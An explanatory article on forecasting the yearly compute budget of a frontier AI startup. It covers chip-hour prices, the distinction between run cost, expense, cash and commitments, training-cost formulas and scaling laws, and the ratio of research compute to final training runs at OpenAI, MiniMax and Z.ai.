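# Forecasting the Compute Budget of a Frontier AI Startup

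## What a compute budget is and which figure is being forecast

A compute budget is the money an AI company spends over some period on compute, the computing power it uses to develop and run its models. Most of this power comes from specialised chips in data centres. The budget matters most at a frontier startup, a company founded with outside funding to build general AI models that match the best of their time. The best-known examples are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified in court in May 2026 that the company spent roughly $30 million on compute in 2017 and expected to spend $50 billion in 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI to Spend $50 Billion on Computing in 2026, Brockman Says*, 2026).

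Regulators want to anticipate such growth because some laws apply only above a threshold. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training takes more than 10^25 FLOP. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication, and is the unit for counting the arithmetic in a training run. Anyone who sets such a threshold, in FLOP or in dollars, needs some idea of which companies will cross it and when. Funders want to know how soon a startup will need more money. People who forecast AI progress also need compute as an input. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, describes the scaling of compute as the key physical trend behind frontier progress.

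### What the money buys

The basic unit of compute is the chip-hour, which is one chip used for one hour, and the usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. The price of renting an H100 on a one-year contract fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimated that chip-hour prices then rose about 30% in 2026 by May. At $2 an hour, renting one chip all year costs $17,520.

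Companies mix Nvidia chips with Google's and Amazon's own designs, so analysts convert them all to H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s with the same computing power. Epoch AI does this by comparing each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2, at 1,299 trillion, counts as about two-thirds of an H100. Real training runs achieve only a share of peak speed, called utilisation. A run at half the utilisation takes twice as long and costs twice as much.

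A company can rent compute by the hour or at short notice, or reserve it for years ahead at a lower price. Anthropic attributed part of its operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 to $5.0 billion of short-term compute that "currently costs significantly more" than comparable capacity under its multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). But Anthropic owes much of the money on its long contracts whether or not it uses the chips (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

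A company can also build its own data centre, though few young companies can afford to. The industry measures data centres by electrical power, and a typical one-gigawatt site costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic moved towards this only in 2026, with a programme named Anthropic Direct. Outside partners secure the land, power and buildings, and Anthropic still leases the compute, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Cloud companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use. This makes forecasting easier, because rent appears in the accounts in the year the company uses the chips, whereas a company that buys its chips pays at the start and spreads the expense over several years.

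### Why compute outweighs salaries

Research compute goes into developing models. It covers experiments, data generation, models that are never released, and the final training runs for those that are. Inference compute runs finished models for users. Epoch AI compared both with staff costs at Anthropic and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they listed on the stock market in January 2026.

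| US$ million | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Inference compute | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (with all other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute as share of total | 70% | 57% | 62% |

The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's own late-2025 projections, and Epoch AI calls it somewhat speculative. The Chinese columns come from the listing documents. Compute is more than half of total spending in all three columns.

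Compute can cost an AI company more than its staff, even though AI researchers are very well paid. An engineer who costs $500,000 a year costs about as much as 29 chips at $2 an hour. A thousand such engineers cost as much as 29,000 chips, and Anthropic probably had access to more than a million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025.

### Four figures that get mixed up

Headlines about what an AI company "spends" on compute may refer to any of four quantities:

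- **The cost of one training run** is the price of the chip time in a final training run (the run, or series of runs, that produces a released model).
- **Compute expense** is what the accounts record as the cost of all compute used in a period, for research and inference together.
- **Cash paid** is what left the bank account for compute in that period.
- **Compute commitments** are contractual promises to pay for compute in future years.

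Tern, an invented startup, pays $2 per chip-hour. This year it trained its one released model on 10,000 chips for 2,000 hours, about twelve weeks, at a cost of $40 million. Over the whole year it spent about $300 million renting an average of 17,000 chips for that run, experiments, abandoned models and serving customers. A cloud company that invested in Tern covered $50 million of that bill with credits. In December Tern signed a five-year contract for 50,000 more chips, worth about $4.4 billion, and paid $400 million of it in advance.

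| Figure for the same year | Tern | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one training run | $40 million | 10,000 chips × 2,000 hours × $2 |
| Compute expense | $300 million | 17,000 chips × 8,760 hours × $2 |
| Cash paid | $650 million | $300 million − $50 million of credits + $400 million in advance |
| Compute commitments | $4 billion | $4.4 billion − $400 million already paid |

The largest is a hundred times the smallest, and every one of them is true.

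Real companies show the same gaps. Where's Your Ed At's *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services* cites press reports that Anthropic burned $5.6 billion of cash in 2024, more than half of it in a one-off payment for access to data centres. That payment alone exceeded the $2.5 billion that Anthropic reportedly spent on cloud compute that year. Credits have the opposite effect, adding an expense without a cash payment. OpenAI's non-cash costs for 2025 included credits for Microsoft's computers, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026), a report on the company's accounts by the Chinese news agency 财联社.

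Commitments cause the most confusion. Anthropic filed to list its shares in October 2026, and within three weeks reports put its commitments at $542–567 billion (Forlini), up to $750 billion including chip leases (Kahn), $895.4 billion (Rijo) and $900.9 billion in EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Some of these totals leave out leases, and the later ones come from amended filings. Only $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. OpenAI's announced commitments of $1.4 trillion over eight years (Fortune, 2025) average $175 billion a year, three and a half times what Brockman expected the company to spend in 2026.

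The figure worth forecasting is yearly compute expense. The cost of a single training run leaves out most compute spending, cash spending fluctuates with advance payments, and commitments can combine twenty years of spending in one number. Expense tracks the computing a company does in the year and is roughly comparable between companies. One weakness in the comparison is the compute that cloud companies use to sell a startup's models to their own customers. Anthropic pays for that compute and books all the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, did not pay for it and booked only a fifth of the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that the choice of accounting treatment changes its figures for the two companies' compute by 10–25%.

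### What a funding round reveals

Startups raise money in rounds, selling shares (or notes that later turn into shares) to investors. A seed round comes first, often when the company is little more than a team and a plan. Series A usually follows, then Series B, and so on. A round's letter doesn't indicate its size. Anthropic's Series A, in May 2021, raised $124 million, which Anthropic (2021) said would pay for "computationally-intensive research".

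A round's size also differs from the company's valuation, the price investors put on the whole business. Early in 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money, and only the $122 billion was money to spend. Some funding arrives in stages. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by capefearadvisors, reports that Amazon has given Anthropic a credit facility that becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering compute.

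A funding round sets a rough ceiling on compute spending. A company with no revenue and no loans can't spend more than it has raised, so Anthropic's $124 million Series A, spread over two years, would allow $62 million a year for everything, including salaries. Actual spending can be far below the ceiling. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion of it on hand. The ceiling also rises when a company raises more money, which is how Anthropic could spend $433 million on compute in 2023, three and a half times its Series A.

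### Growth factors and doubling times

A growth factor is the number by which spending multiplies in a year. If spending starts at S and grows by a factor g each year, after n years it is S × gⁿ. Some sources give a doubling time instead, and the conversion is

doubling time in months = 12 × ln 2 ÷ ln g,

or, going the other way with a doubling time of T months, g = 2^(12/T). As a check, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the computing power of newly sold AI chips growing about 2.5 times a year and doubling every 9 months. The formula gives 9.1.

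| Growth factor | Doubling time | Multiple after five years | $50 million becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 months | 32 | $1.6 billion |
| 3 | 7.6 months | 243 | $12 billion |
| 4 | 6 months | 1,024 | $51 billion |

If two compute budgets start at the same size and one triples every year while the other quadruples, they differ by a factor of more than four after five years. A forecaster who gets the starting figure exactly right but the growth factor slightly wrong will therefore still miss badly.

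The average yearly growth factor between two figures is the nth root of the later figure divided by the earlier one, where n is the number of years between them. Brockman's figures of $30 million and $50 billion are nine years apart. Their ratio is about 1,670, and its ninth root gives an average growth factor of 2.3 per year.

An annualised figure (journalists often say "run rate") is a recent month or quarter scaled up to a full year. For a fast-growing company it is much higher than what the company spent over the past twelve months, so dividing an annualised figure by an ordinary yearly total overstates growth. If spending grows smoothly by a factor of g each year, the rate at the end of a year is ln g ÷ (1 − 1/g) times that year's total, which is 1.4 times when spending doubles each year and 1.85 times when it quadruples. Anthropic's reported cloud spending grew 2.7 times between 2024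 and 2025, from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion, which implies a rate of about $4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Epoch AI gets the same number assuming smooth growth, and anything from $2.5 billion to $5 billion under other assumptions.

Spending, electrical capacity and computing power can also grow at different rates. In 2025 OpenAI's reported cloud spending grew by a factor of 2.4, while the electrical capacity it used grew by a factor of 3.2 and its computing power, by Epoch AI's estimate, by about 4.5. Part of the difference arises because the spending figures are yearly totals and the other two are year-end levels. Much of the rest comes from newer chips, which do more arithmetic per watt and per dollar. Forecasting a budget from the growth in computing power will therefore usually make the forecast too high.

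### Which numbers to trust

Audited accounts are the best evidence, because outside accountants have checked them. But Rijo notes that the interim statements behind Anthropic's third-quarter results are unaudited, and the cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard warning that the US securities regulator has not judged the document's accuracy. Press summaries of accounts can also be wrong, so it is worth checking the filing itself. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research alone in the first half of 2026. But Forlini reports $5.6 billion for all compute in the second quarter, and the reported first-quarter figure was around $3 billion, for a total of less than $9 billion.

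Sworn testimony comes next. A witness who lies risks prosecution, but witnesses also speak in round numbers, and Brockman's $50 billion was what he expected in May for the full year.

Leaked documents vary widely in reliability. The blogger Ed Zitron obtained OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025, which the Financial Times verified (Zitron, 2026, *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*). These are nearly as good as a published filing, but their categories may not be the ones a forecaster needs. For example, the $19.18 billion for research and development that Tolomia (2026) took from them in *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* includes researchers' pay as well as compute. A much less reliable leak is a memo in which OpenAI told its investors how much data-centre capacity Anthropic had. The memo implied that Anthropic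 had about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, while Anthropic's reported cloud bill was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI uses the memo but warns that it may be biased, and allows for a larger error.

Outside estimates can be no better than the disclosures and leaks behind them. Careful ones include a range and a check by a second method. Epoch AI used electrical power to estimate OpenAI's fleet at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Its estimate from reported spending was 1.64 million. But for the end of 2024, the same two methods gave 384,000 and 506,000, and that gap of about a third seems a fair guide to how far off a good estimate can be.

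Company announcements about the future deserve the least trust. In February 2026 OpenAI was aiming for roughly $600 billion of compute spending through 2030, according to The Standard's *OpenAI projects US50 billion spending on computing power this year Brockman says*. By July its investor presentation listed $856 billion, according to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*. An announcement that a funding round has closed deserves more trust because it describes something that has already happened.

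Even with perfect figures, a forecaster must choose which companies to compare a new startup with. This set of similar past cases is the reference class, and it supplies the base rate, the usual frequency or size of an outcome. The best figures come from companies that lasted, because detailed accounts mostly become public when a company lists its shares, and courts and reporters take most interest in the largest companies. Estimating from those companies alone, and leaving out the startups that failed or withdrew, is survivorship bias, and it makes the typical budget appear to grow faster than it does.

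## What one frontier training run costs

The cost of a final training run depends on how many FLOP it needs, how fast each chip performs them, and the price of a chip-hour. Outsiders can often estimate all three from public information, so a single run is the easiest part of a compute budget to price.

### How much arithmetic a model needs

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens (a token is a word or part of a word) and adjusts the parameters so that it gets better at predicting the next one. Each prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working out the adjustments takes about 4 more. This gives the standard rule:

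training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives training compute as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of training tokens. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, this is about 5.9×10^23 FLOP.

Under this rule, a developer can use the same number of FLOP to train a big model on a little text or a small model on a lot of text. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) studied this choice in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* by measuring loss, a score for how badly a model predicts text. They found that loss falls along a smooth curve, a power law, as model size, data or compute grows, and that some of these trends hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. From them, Kaplan and colleagues concluded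 that the best use of compute was to train a very large model on relatively little data. In their formulas, the ideal model size grows as C^0.73 and the ideal amount of data as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.4 times bigger and use 1.9 times as much text.

Two years later, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) got a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained over 400 models, ranging from 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With ten times the compute, each should grow about 3.2 times. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, using the same compute as the earlier 280-billion-parameter Gopher. Chinchilla had four times as much training data and beat Gopher across a wide range of tests. People usually summarise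 the result as 20 training tokens per parameter.

Both results are now mostly of historical interest, because developers no longer aim only for the lowest loss from a given amount of training compute. They also want to limit the compute needed to run the model afterwards, which is about 2 FLOP per parameter per token and so is lower for a smaller model. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) compares two models that reach the same loss and then process 200 billion tokens for users. A 7-billion-parameter model trained the Chinchilla way on 276 billion tokens takes 1.44×10^22 FLOP in all, while a 5.4-billion-parameter model trained on 367 billion tokens takes 1.40×10^22, a saving of only 2.6%. The saving is 9% in another case, where the models process almost twice as many tokens for users as the Chinchilla-style model trained on. Popular models can process far more text for users than they trained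 on, so developers now routinely train on many more than 20 tokens per parameter.

Many recent models also use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the rule applies to only the active parameters. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese developer DeepSeek released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter, so the rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP.

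Reinforcement learning is a bigger problem for the rule. In this stage of training, the model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. The developer pays to generate every attempt, including the ones it throws away, and chips usually run well below their peak speed while generating text. None of this appears in a count of training tokens. The omission hardly matters for DeepSeek-V3, because DeepSeek's technical report attributes only 5,000 of 2.8 million chip-hours to everything done after the model had learned from text. But when xAI, the AI company Elon Musk founded in 2023, announced its Grok 4 model in July 2025, it described its reinforcement learning as at "pretraining scale", where pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from text. If the two stages cost the same, the 6ND rule covers only half of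 their total cost. Developers rarely publish how much compute each stage used, so for recent models it is safer to start from an estimate of total FLOP or chip-hours than from the model's size.

### From FLOP to dollars

The cost formula is

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation) × price per chip-hour,

with the speed in FLOP per hour. Take a run of 5×10^26 FLOP, which is Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest run in its records. An H100 peaks at 989 trillion operations a second in 16-bit arithmetic, the usual format for training (its 8-bit speed is twice that). At 40% utilisation it achieves 396 trillion a second, or 1.42×10^18 an hour. The run therefore takes about 350 million chip-hours, which cost $0.7 billion at $2 an hour.

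At 30% utilisation, the same run costs $0.94 billion. Doing most of the arithmetic in 8-bit format can cut the cost by up to half, although 8-bit training usually achieves a lower share of its higher peak throughput.

By the same formula, older frontier models have become cheap to train. Chinchilla's training would cost less than $1 million on H100s at $2 an hour. A run at the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cost about $14 million, which a startup with a decent Series A could easily afford. Tern, the invented startup with a $40 million run, would reach 2.8×10^25 FLOP, above the threshold but only about an eighteenth of Grok 4's training compute.

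The main case is hard to redo with current chips because sources give very different prices for them. Nvidia's B200, from its newer Blackwell generation, peaks at about 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so the run would need only 154 million chip-hours. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, lists a B200 at $3.68 an hour in April 2026. The cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand price to $8.50 from 1 October, according to *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*, a Chinese news report from TMTPost. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November but doesn't name the index it uses.

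| Chip and hourly price | Million chip-hours | Cost of 5×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at $2.00 | 351 | $0.70 billion |
| H100 at $2.95 (EconoTimes, late November 2026) | 351 | $1.04 billion |
| B200 at $3.68 (SemiAnalysis, April 2026) | 154 | $0.57 billion |
| B200 at $8.50 (Nebius, from October 2026) | 154 | $1.31 billion |
| B200 at $9.52 (EconoTimes, late November 2026) | 154 | $1.47 billion |

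Rising rents explain only a little of the spread between the B200 rows. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that B200 rents for immediate use rose 28% between May and November 2026, while rents on twelve-month contracts rose 22% and on two-year contracts 14%. The rest of the gap probably comes from different kinds of deal. Advertised prices are also higher than what customers pay. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the median advertised H100 rent was $3.53 an hour, while an index of actual transactions was $2.74.

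A frontier startup would normally reserve chips for at least a year. Raising SemiAnalysis' April figure by 22% gives about $4.50 an hour, which puts the run at $0.69 billion, almost exactly what it cost on H100s at $2 an hour. This estimate is rough because it combines two firms' data. A startup that had to rent at short notice in November could have paid twice as much, in which case the older H100s would have been cheaper.

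Projecting the 2026 price rises forward would be a mistake. The cheapest H100 terms in SemiAnalysis' table rose from $1.45–1.95 an hour in October 2025 to $2.10–2.70 in April 2026, and SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes a market in early 2026 with almost nothing left to rent. But The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports a sudden oversupply more recently. A five-year forecast should therefore use a price that is reasonable in both shortage and oversupply, rather than the latest weekly quote.

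### What past runs cost

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, by Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), is the standard study of how these costs have grown. They started with a database of 796 notable models and kept the 276 that were released between October 2015 and the end of 2023 and had an estimate of training compute. They defined frontier models as those that were among the ten most compute-intensive when released, which left 41.

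Their preferred method treats the developer as the owner of its chips. Chips lose value as better ones come out, by about 28% a year on the study's assumptions, and the run has to bear the value that its chips lose while it lasts:

hardware cost of a run ≈ value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32

Here 8,760 is the number of hours in a year, and 0.32 is the yearly logarithmic rate of decline. The value per chip includes its share of the server and the network. At $30,000, a chip costs about $1.10 an hour before electricity. On average, the chips themselves made up 44% of the cost of a run, the rest of the servers 29%, networking 17% and energy 9%.

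By this method GPT-4, the OpenAI model of March 2023, cost $40 million to train, and Google's Gemini Ultra cost $30 million. Costs at the frontier grew by a factor of 2.4 a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, Cottier and colleagues priced the same chip-hours at cloud rental rates. The growth factor barely changed, at 2.5, but costs were about twice as high on average. They prefer the ownership method because large developers own their chips or negotiate private deals. A young startup that rents is likely to pay closer to the cloud figure, so training GPT-4 would probably have cost it about $80 million.

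The hardware used to train GPT-4 cost about $800 million to buy, twenty times the cost of the run. Neither figure above counts that full price. Microsoft owned the computers, so it had to put up the money instead of OpenAI.

Compounded over five years, the confidence interval runs from a 32-fold to a 205-fold rise in cost. It also leaves out some of the uncertainty, because Google doesn't sell its TPU chips and Cottier and colleagues had to guess their price. They took a middle value between the chips' estimated manufacturing cost and the price of a similar Nvidia chip, which for one TPU generation were $2,203 and $12,119. Excluding the models that depend on such guesses leaves 22 models and raises the annual growth factor to 3.0, with an interval of 2.4 to 3.7. The study also omits the costs of data-centre buildings and of acquiring training data. A forecaster who needs a single growth factor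 can defend 2.4, but anything from 2 to 3.5 fits the data reasonably well.

### Estimates for 2025 and 2026

The best-documented recent run is Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that it cost $490 million, based on 246 million H100-hours at $1.90 to $2.20 an hour. That is about twelve times the figure for GPT-4, from a little over two years earlier. A second method, which counts depreciation and electricity instead of rent, also gives $490 million, but it uses the same 246 million hours, so the agreement doesn't confirm that number. Epoch AI derived the hours from what it knew about Grok 3 and from xAI's public statements, which it calls "often vague". If the hours are off by half, the cost is too, and the narrow range of rents doesn't include that uncertainty.

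The worked case came out $0.2 billion higher for the same number of FLOP, entirely because of chip speed. Fitting 5×10^26 FLOP into 246 million chip-hours requires 565 trillion operations a second from each chip, which is 57% of the H100's 16-bit peak or 29% of its 8-bit peak. Either is possible, and outsiders can't tell which is closer to the truth. They can estimate the cost of a model this size to within roughly 40% at best.

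Little public data exists on training costs in 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the inflation-adjusted cost of the most expensive run to date in Epoch AI's database. As of July 2026, that record was only about ten times the cost of GPT-4. Taken at face value, this means the record has grown by a factor of 2.0 a year since March 2023, but Grok 4 had already reached roughly the same level a year earlier. Companies may have stopped making their largest runs larger. Given how quickly their total compute was growing, it seems more likely that they stopped publishing enough for anyone to estimate the cost.

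If training costs grow by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 in the year after Grok 4, a frontier run in mid-2026 would cost $1.2–1.7 billion, though this extrapolates from one uncertain estimate. Hardware sets a looser upper limit. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). Using all of it for a hundred days would take 3.6 billion H100-hours and cost about $7 billion at $2 per H100-hour. A much more expensive run would need several sites or most of a year.

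### How growth in compute turns into growth in cost

The compute that goes into training frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6. Cost has grown more slowly because chips have improved. Epoch AI finds that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. Dividing one by the other gives

growth in cost ≈ 5 ÷ 1.49 ≈ 3.4 a year,

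which is close to the 3.5 that Epoch AI reports for training costs. With compute growth of 4 or 6 instead of 5, the answer is 2.7 or 4.0. This is well above the 2.4 of Cottier and colleagues, partly because their data go back to 2015, cover all kinds of AI model and stop in 2023.

Chip performance per dollar improves in jumps. It hardly changed until mid-2024, then about doubled as buyers switched to Blackwell chips. That measure is based on purchase prices, so a startup that rents chips may not see the gain for a while. Rental prices rose in 2026, so a dollar spent on renting probably bought no more compute than it had in 2025. In a year like that, a startup that rents five times as much compute pays roughly five times as much.

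The other complication is that training runs have been getting longer. Compute can grow because developers use more chips, because each chip is faster, or because the run lasts longer. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth since 2018 to longer runs. In multiplicative terms, if compute grows fivefold a year, longer runs contribute a factor of 1.7 and the other two sources a factor of 2.9. Runs can't keep getting longer at that rate, since a developer that trains for too long finishes with a model built on outdated chips and methods. Epoch AI thinks the trend could end around 2027. If it did and nothing replaced it, training compute would grow 2.9 times a year and its cost about 2.0 times a year (2.9 ÷ 1.49). Over five years, the cost would multiply by 32 instead of about 450. Developers could make up for the lost growth by adding chips faster, if they can get the money and the electricity.

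Another reason to separate out run length when forecasting a budget is that a startup that rents a cluster for the whole year pays the same rent whether its final run takes one month or four. The four-month run is counted as costing four times as much, but the extra hours come out of experiments or idle time. Some of the growth in the cost of single runs therefore doesn't increase the budget. If a third of compute growth came from longer runs, the underlying cost of the cluster grew by a factor closer to 2 a year than 3.4.

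### Do scaling laws force a company to spend more?

Cottier and colleagues begin their paper with the well-supported claim that better models need exponentially more compute. It doesn't follow that AI companies will have to spend exponentially more, though people often draw that conclusion from scaling laws.

A scaling law relates an amount of compute to a level of loss, but it doesn't determine what level a company needs. The curves could be used to argue for stopping as easily as for scaling up, since each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent. A company satisfied with a fixed level of loss would see its training costs fall. If chips keep improving by 49% a year, the $0.7 billion run of 5×10^26 FLOP will cost less than $0.1 billion in five years, even without better training methods.

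Competition drives costs up. Customers can switch to a better model, and investors who funded a frontier company expect a frontier model, so a startup has to match its rivals' latest releases. That standard rises quickly. The first model trained on more than 10^26 FLOP came out in February 2025, and Epoch AI projects that there will be about 30 by the start of 2027.

Because the need to spend comes from rivals rather than from the scaling laws, a forecaster should look at whether those rivals can keep raising money. If they couldn't, the need could weaken quickly even if the scaling curves stayed the same. It also depends on how much a startup loses by being a year behind. A company selling to programmers who always want the best model may lose a great deal, while one selling cheap, adequate models, or models for a language or industry that the leaders neglect, might lose very little.

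### The cheaper route

DeepSeek-V3 is the usual example of a near-frontier model trained for much less money. According to its technical report, training took 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, Nvidia's version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, this comes to $5.6 million. That is about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-4, released 21 months before DeepSeek-V3, and about 1% of the estimate for Grok 4, released seven months after it.

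DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure is believable. The 6ND rule gives 3.3×10^24 FLOP for the run, which the chips could have finished in the reported time at about 35% of their 16-bit peak. But people have misinterpreted the figure. The report states that it covers only the official training and excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design and data. The figure also leaves out salaries. DeepSeek used its own cluster of 2,048 chips and calculated the cost from a notional rent, so it didn't pay this sum to anyone. The run took 57 days, and at the same rent the cluster would cost $36 million for a full year, before counting any other chips that DeepSeek used for research.

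Followers have two advantages. Most of a leader's research compute goes to finding out what works (final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's in 2024), and Epoch AI points out that a competitor who learns the answer could replicate the results for a fraction of the original cost. Followers also buy computing power later, when it is cheaper. Neither advantage helps a company that wants to be first, because it has nobody ahead of it to learn from.

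The $5.6 million cost of DeepSeek's training run is a poor guide to a yearly budget, even for companies behind the frontier. MiniMax and Z.ai both trailed the American leaders in 2025, yet MiniMax spent 25 times that amount on research compute in nine months, and Z.ai spent 33 times that amount in six.

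## From one training run to a year's compute bill

Epoch AI estimates that the final training runs for the models OpenAI released between April 2024 and March 2025 cost about $480 million in total. OpenAI spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2024, fourteen times as much. A forecaster who added up the training costs of the released models would have greatly underestimated the compute budget, even if each cost was correct.

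Part of the gap between the cost of a training run and a year's compute bill arises because a startup may reserve chips for a year but need them for its final run for only a few months. DeepSeek's run took 57 days, so a full year of its cluster would cost 6.4 times as much. The company has to find other uses for the chips in the remaining ten months, which isn't hard in practice.

### Where the rest of the compute goes

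Much of the year's compute bill goes to experiments. Before a developer commits $100 million to a run, it tests changes to the model's design and data on small models and then on bigger ones, because an idea that helps a small model may not help a large one. Some of these experiments are whole models that turn out too weak to release, but a chip-hour spent on them costs the same as one spent on a released model. Developers also use compute to run existing models that write training data for new ones.

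Post-training is everything a developer does to a model after it has learned from text, including reinforcement learning. The post-training that goes into a released model counts as part of its final run, while failed attempts count as experiments. A developer can also build many releases on a single base model. Epoch AI estimates that the extra compute for OpenAI's o-series reasoning models was between 1% and 30% of what their base models took. Pricing every release as a new flagship model would therefore overestimate the compute bill.

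AI systems that do research are a newer use. Anthropic counted more than a billion decisions by its internal AI agents in August 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Running those agents takes chips, and the agents also think up more experiments to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more compute for them, because ideas are worth little until someone tests them. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

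software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If AI tools double the labour and compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.46. Doubling the compute as well gives the full factor of 2. The direction of this argument is convincing, but the exponents don't help forecast a budget. Under the formula, a company would make the most progress by spending 45% of its money on compute and 55% on labour. In the first half of 2025, however, Z.ai's research compute cost two and a half times its entire payroll.

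The last big use is serving customers, which depends on how many there are and how much they use the models.

### How large a share the final runs take

The best evidence on the ratio comes from *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026), a study for Epoch AI of OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai. For each company, Denain and Wu divided their estimate of the cost of a year's final runs by the company's spending on research compute.

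MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research compute when they went public. OpenAI's figures come from press reports about documents it showed investors in September 2024, which included projections for the last quarter of the year. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion in 2024, with $3 billion going to "training" compute and $2 billion to "research" compute. OpenAI spread the cost of the research compute over several years, at $1 billion a year, and Epoch AI assumed that this meant two years. If it meant three, the total would be $6 billion and the share spent on final training runs would fall from 9.6% to 8%.

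No company disclosed the cost of its final training runs, so Denain and Wu had to estimate it. They took the FLOP for each model from Epoch AI's database and applied the training-run cost formula, assuming $1.50–3.00 per chip-hour and utilisation of 15–35% for learning from text. They assumed much lower utilisation for reinforcement learning, though their article gives 5–20% in one place and 1–10% in another. They then ran 50,000 simulations with values drawn mostly from these ranges. Each simulation used the same price and utilisation for every model, because they reasoned that these depend more on the market and the period than on the model. Drawing separate values for each model would have let the errors partly cancel out, making the results look more precise than they are.

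They also compared each company's spending with the models it released one quarter later, because a company pays for research months before a model comes out.

OpenAI's GPT-4.5 needed a different method because more was known about its chips than about its FLOP. Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days. The geometric midpoints of these ranges and of the same price range give a cost of about $390 million. GPT-4.5 therefore accounts for roughly four-fifths of OpenAI's final-run spending, so a wrong guess about its cluster would shift the ratio.

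Final runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute at OpenAI, 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Total research compute was therefore 10.4, 4.4 and 8.1 times the compute used for final runs, respectively, so a startup's research compute might cost roughly 4 to 10 times as much as its final runs.

The table applies them to a startup that spends $100 million a year on final runs. It then adds inference compute to research compute, using each company's ratio of the two, to get the whole compute bill.

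| If the startup resembles | Research compute | Inference compute | Total compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | $440 million | $120 million | $560 million |
| Z.ai | $810 million | $40 million | $850 million |
| OpenAI in 2024 | $1,040 million | $380 million | $1,420 million |

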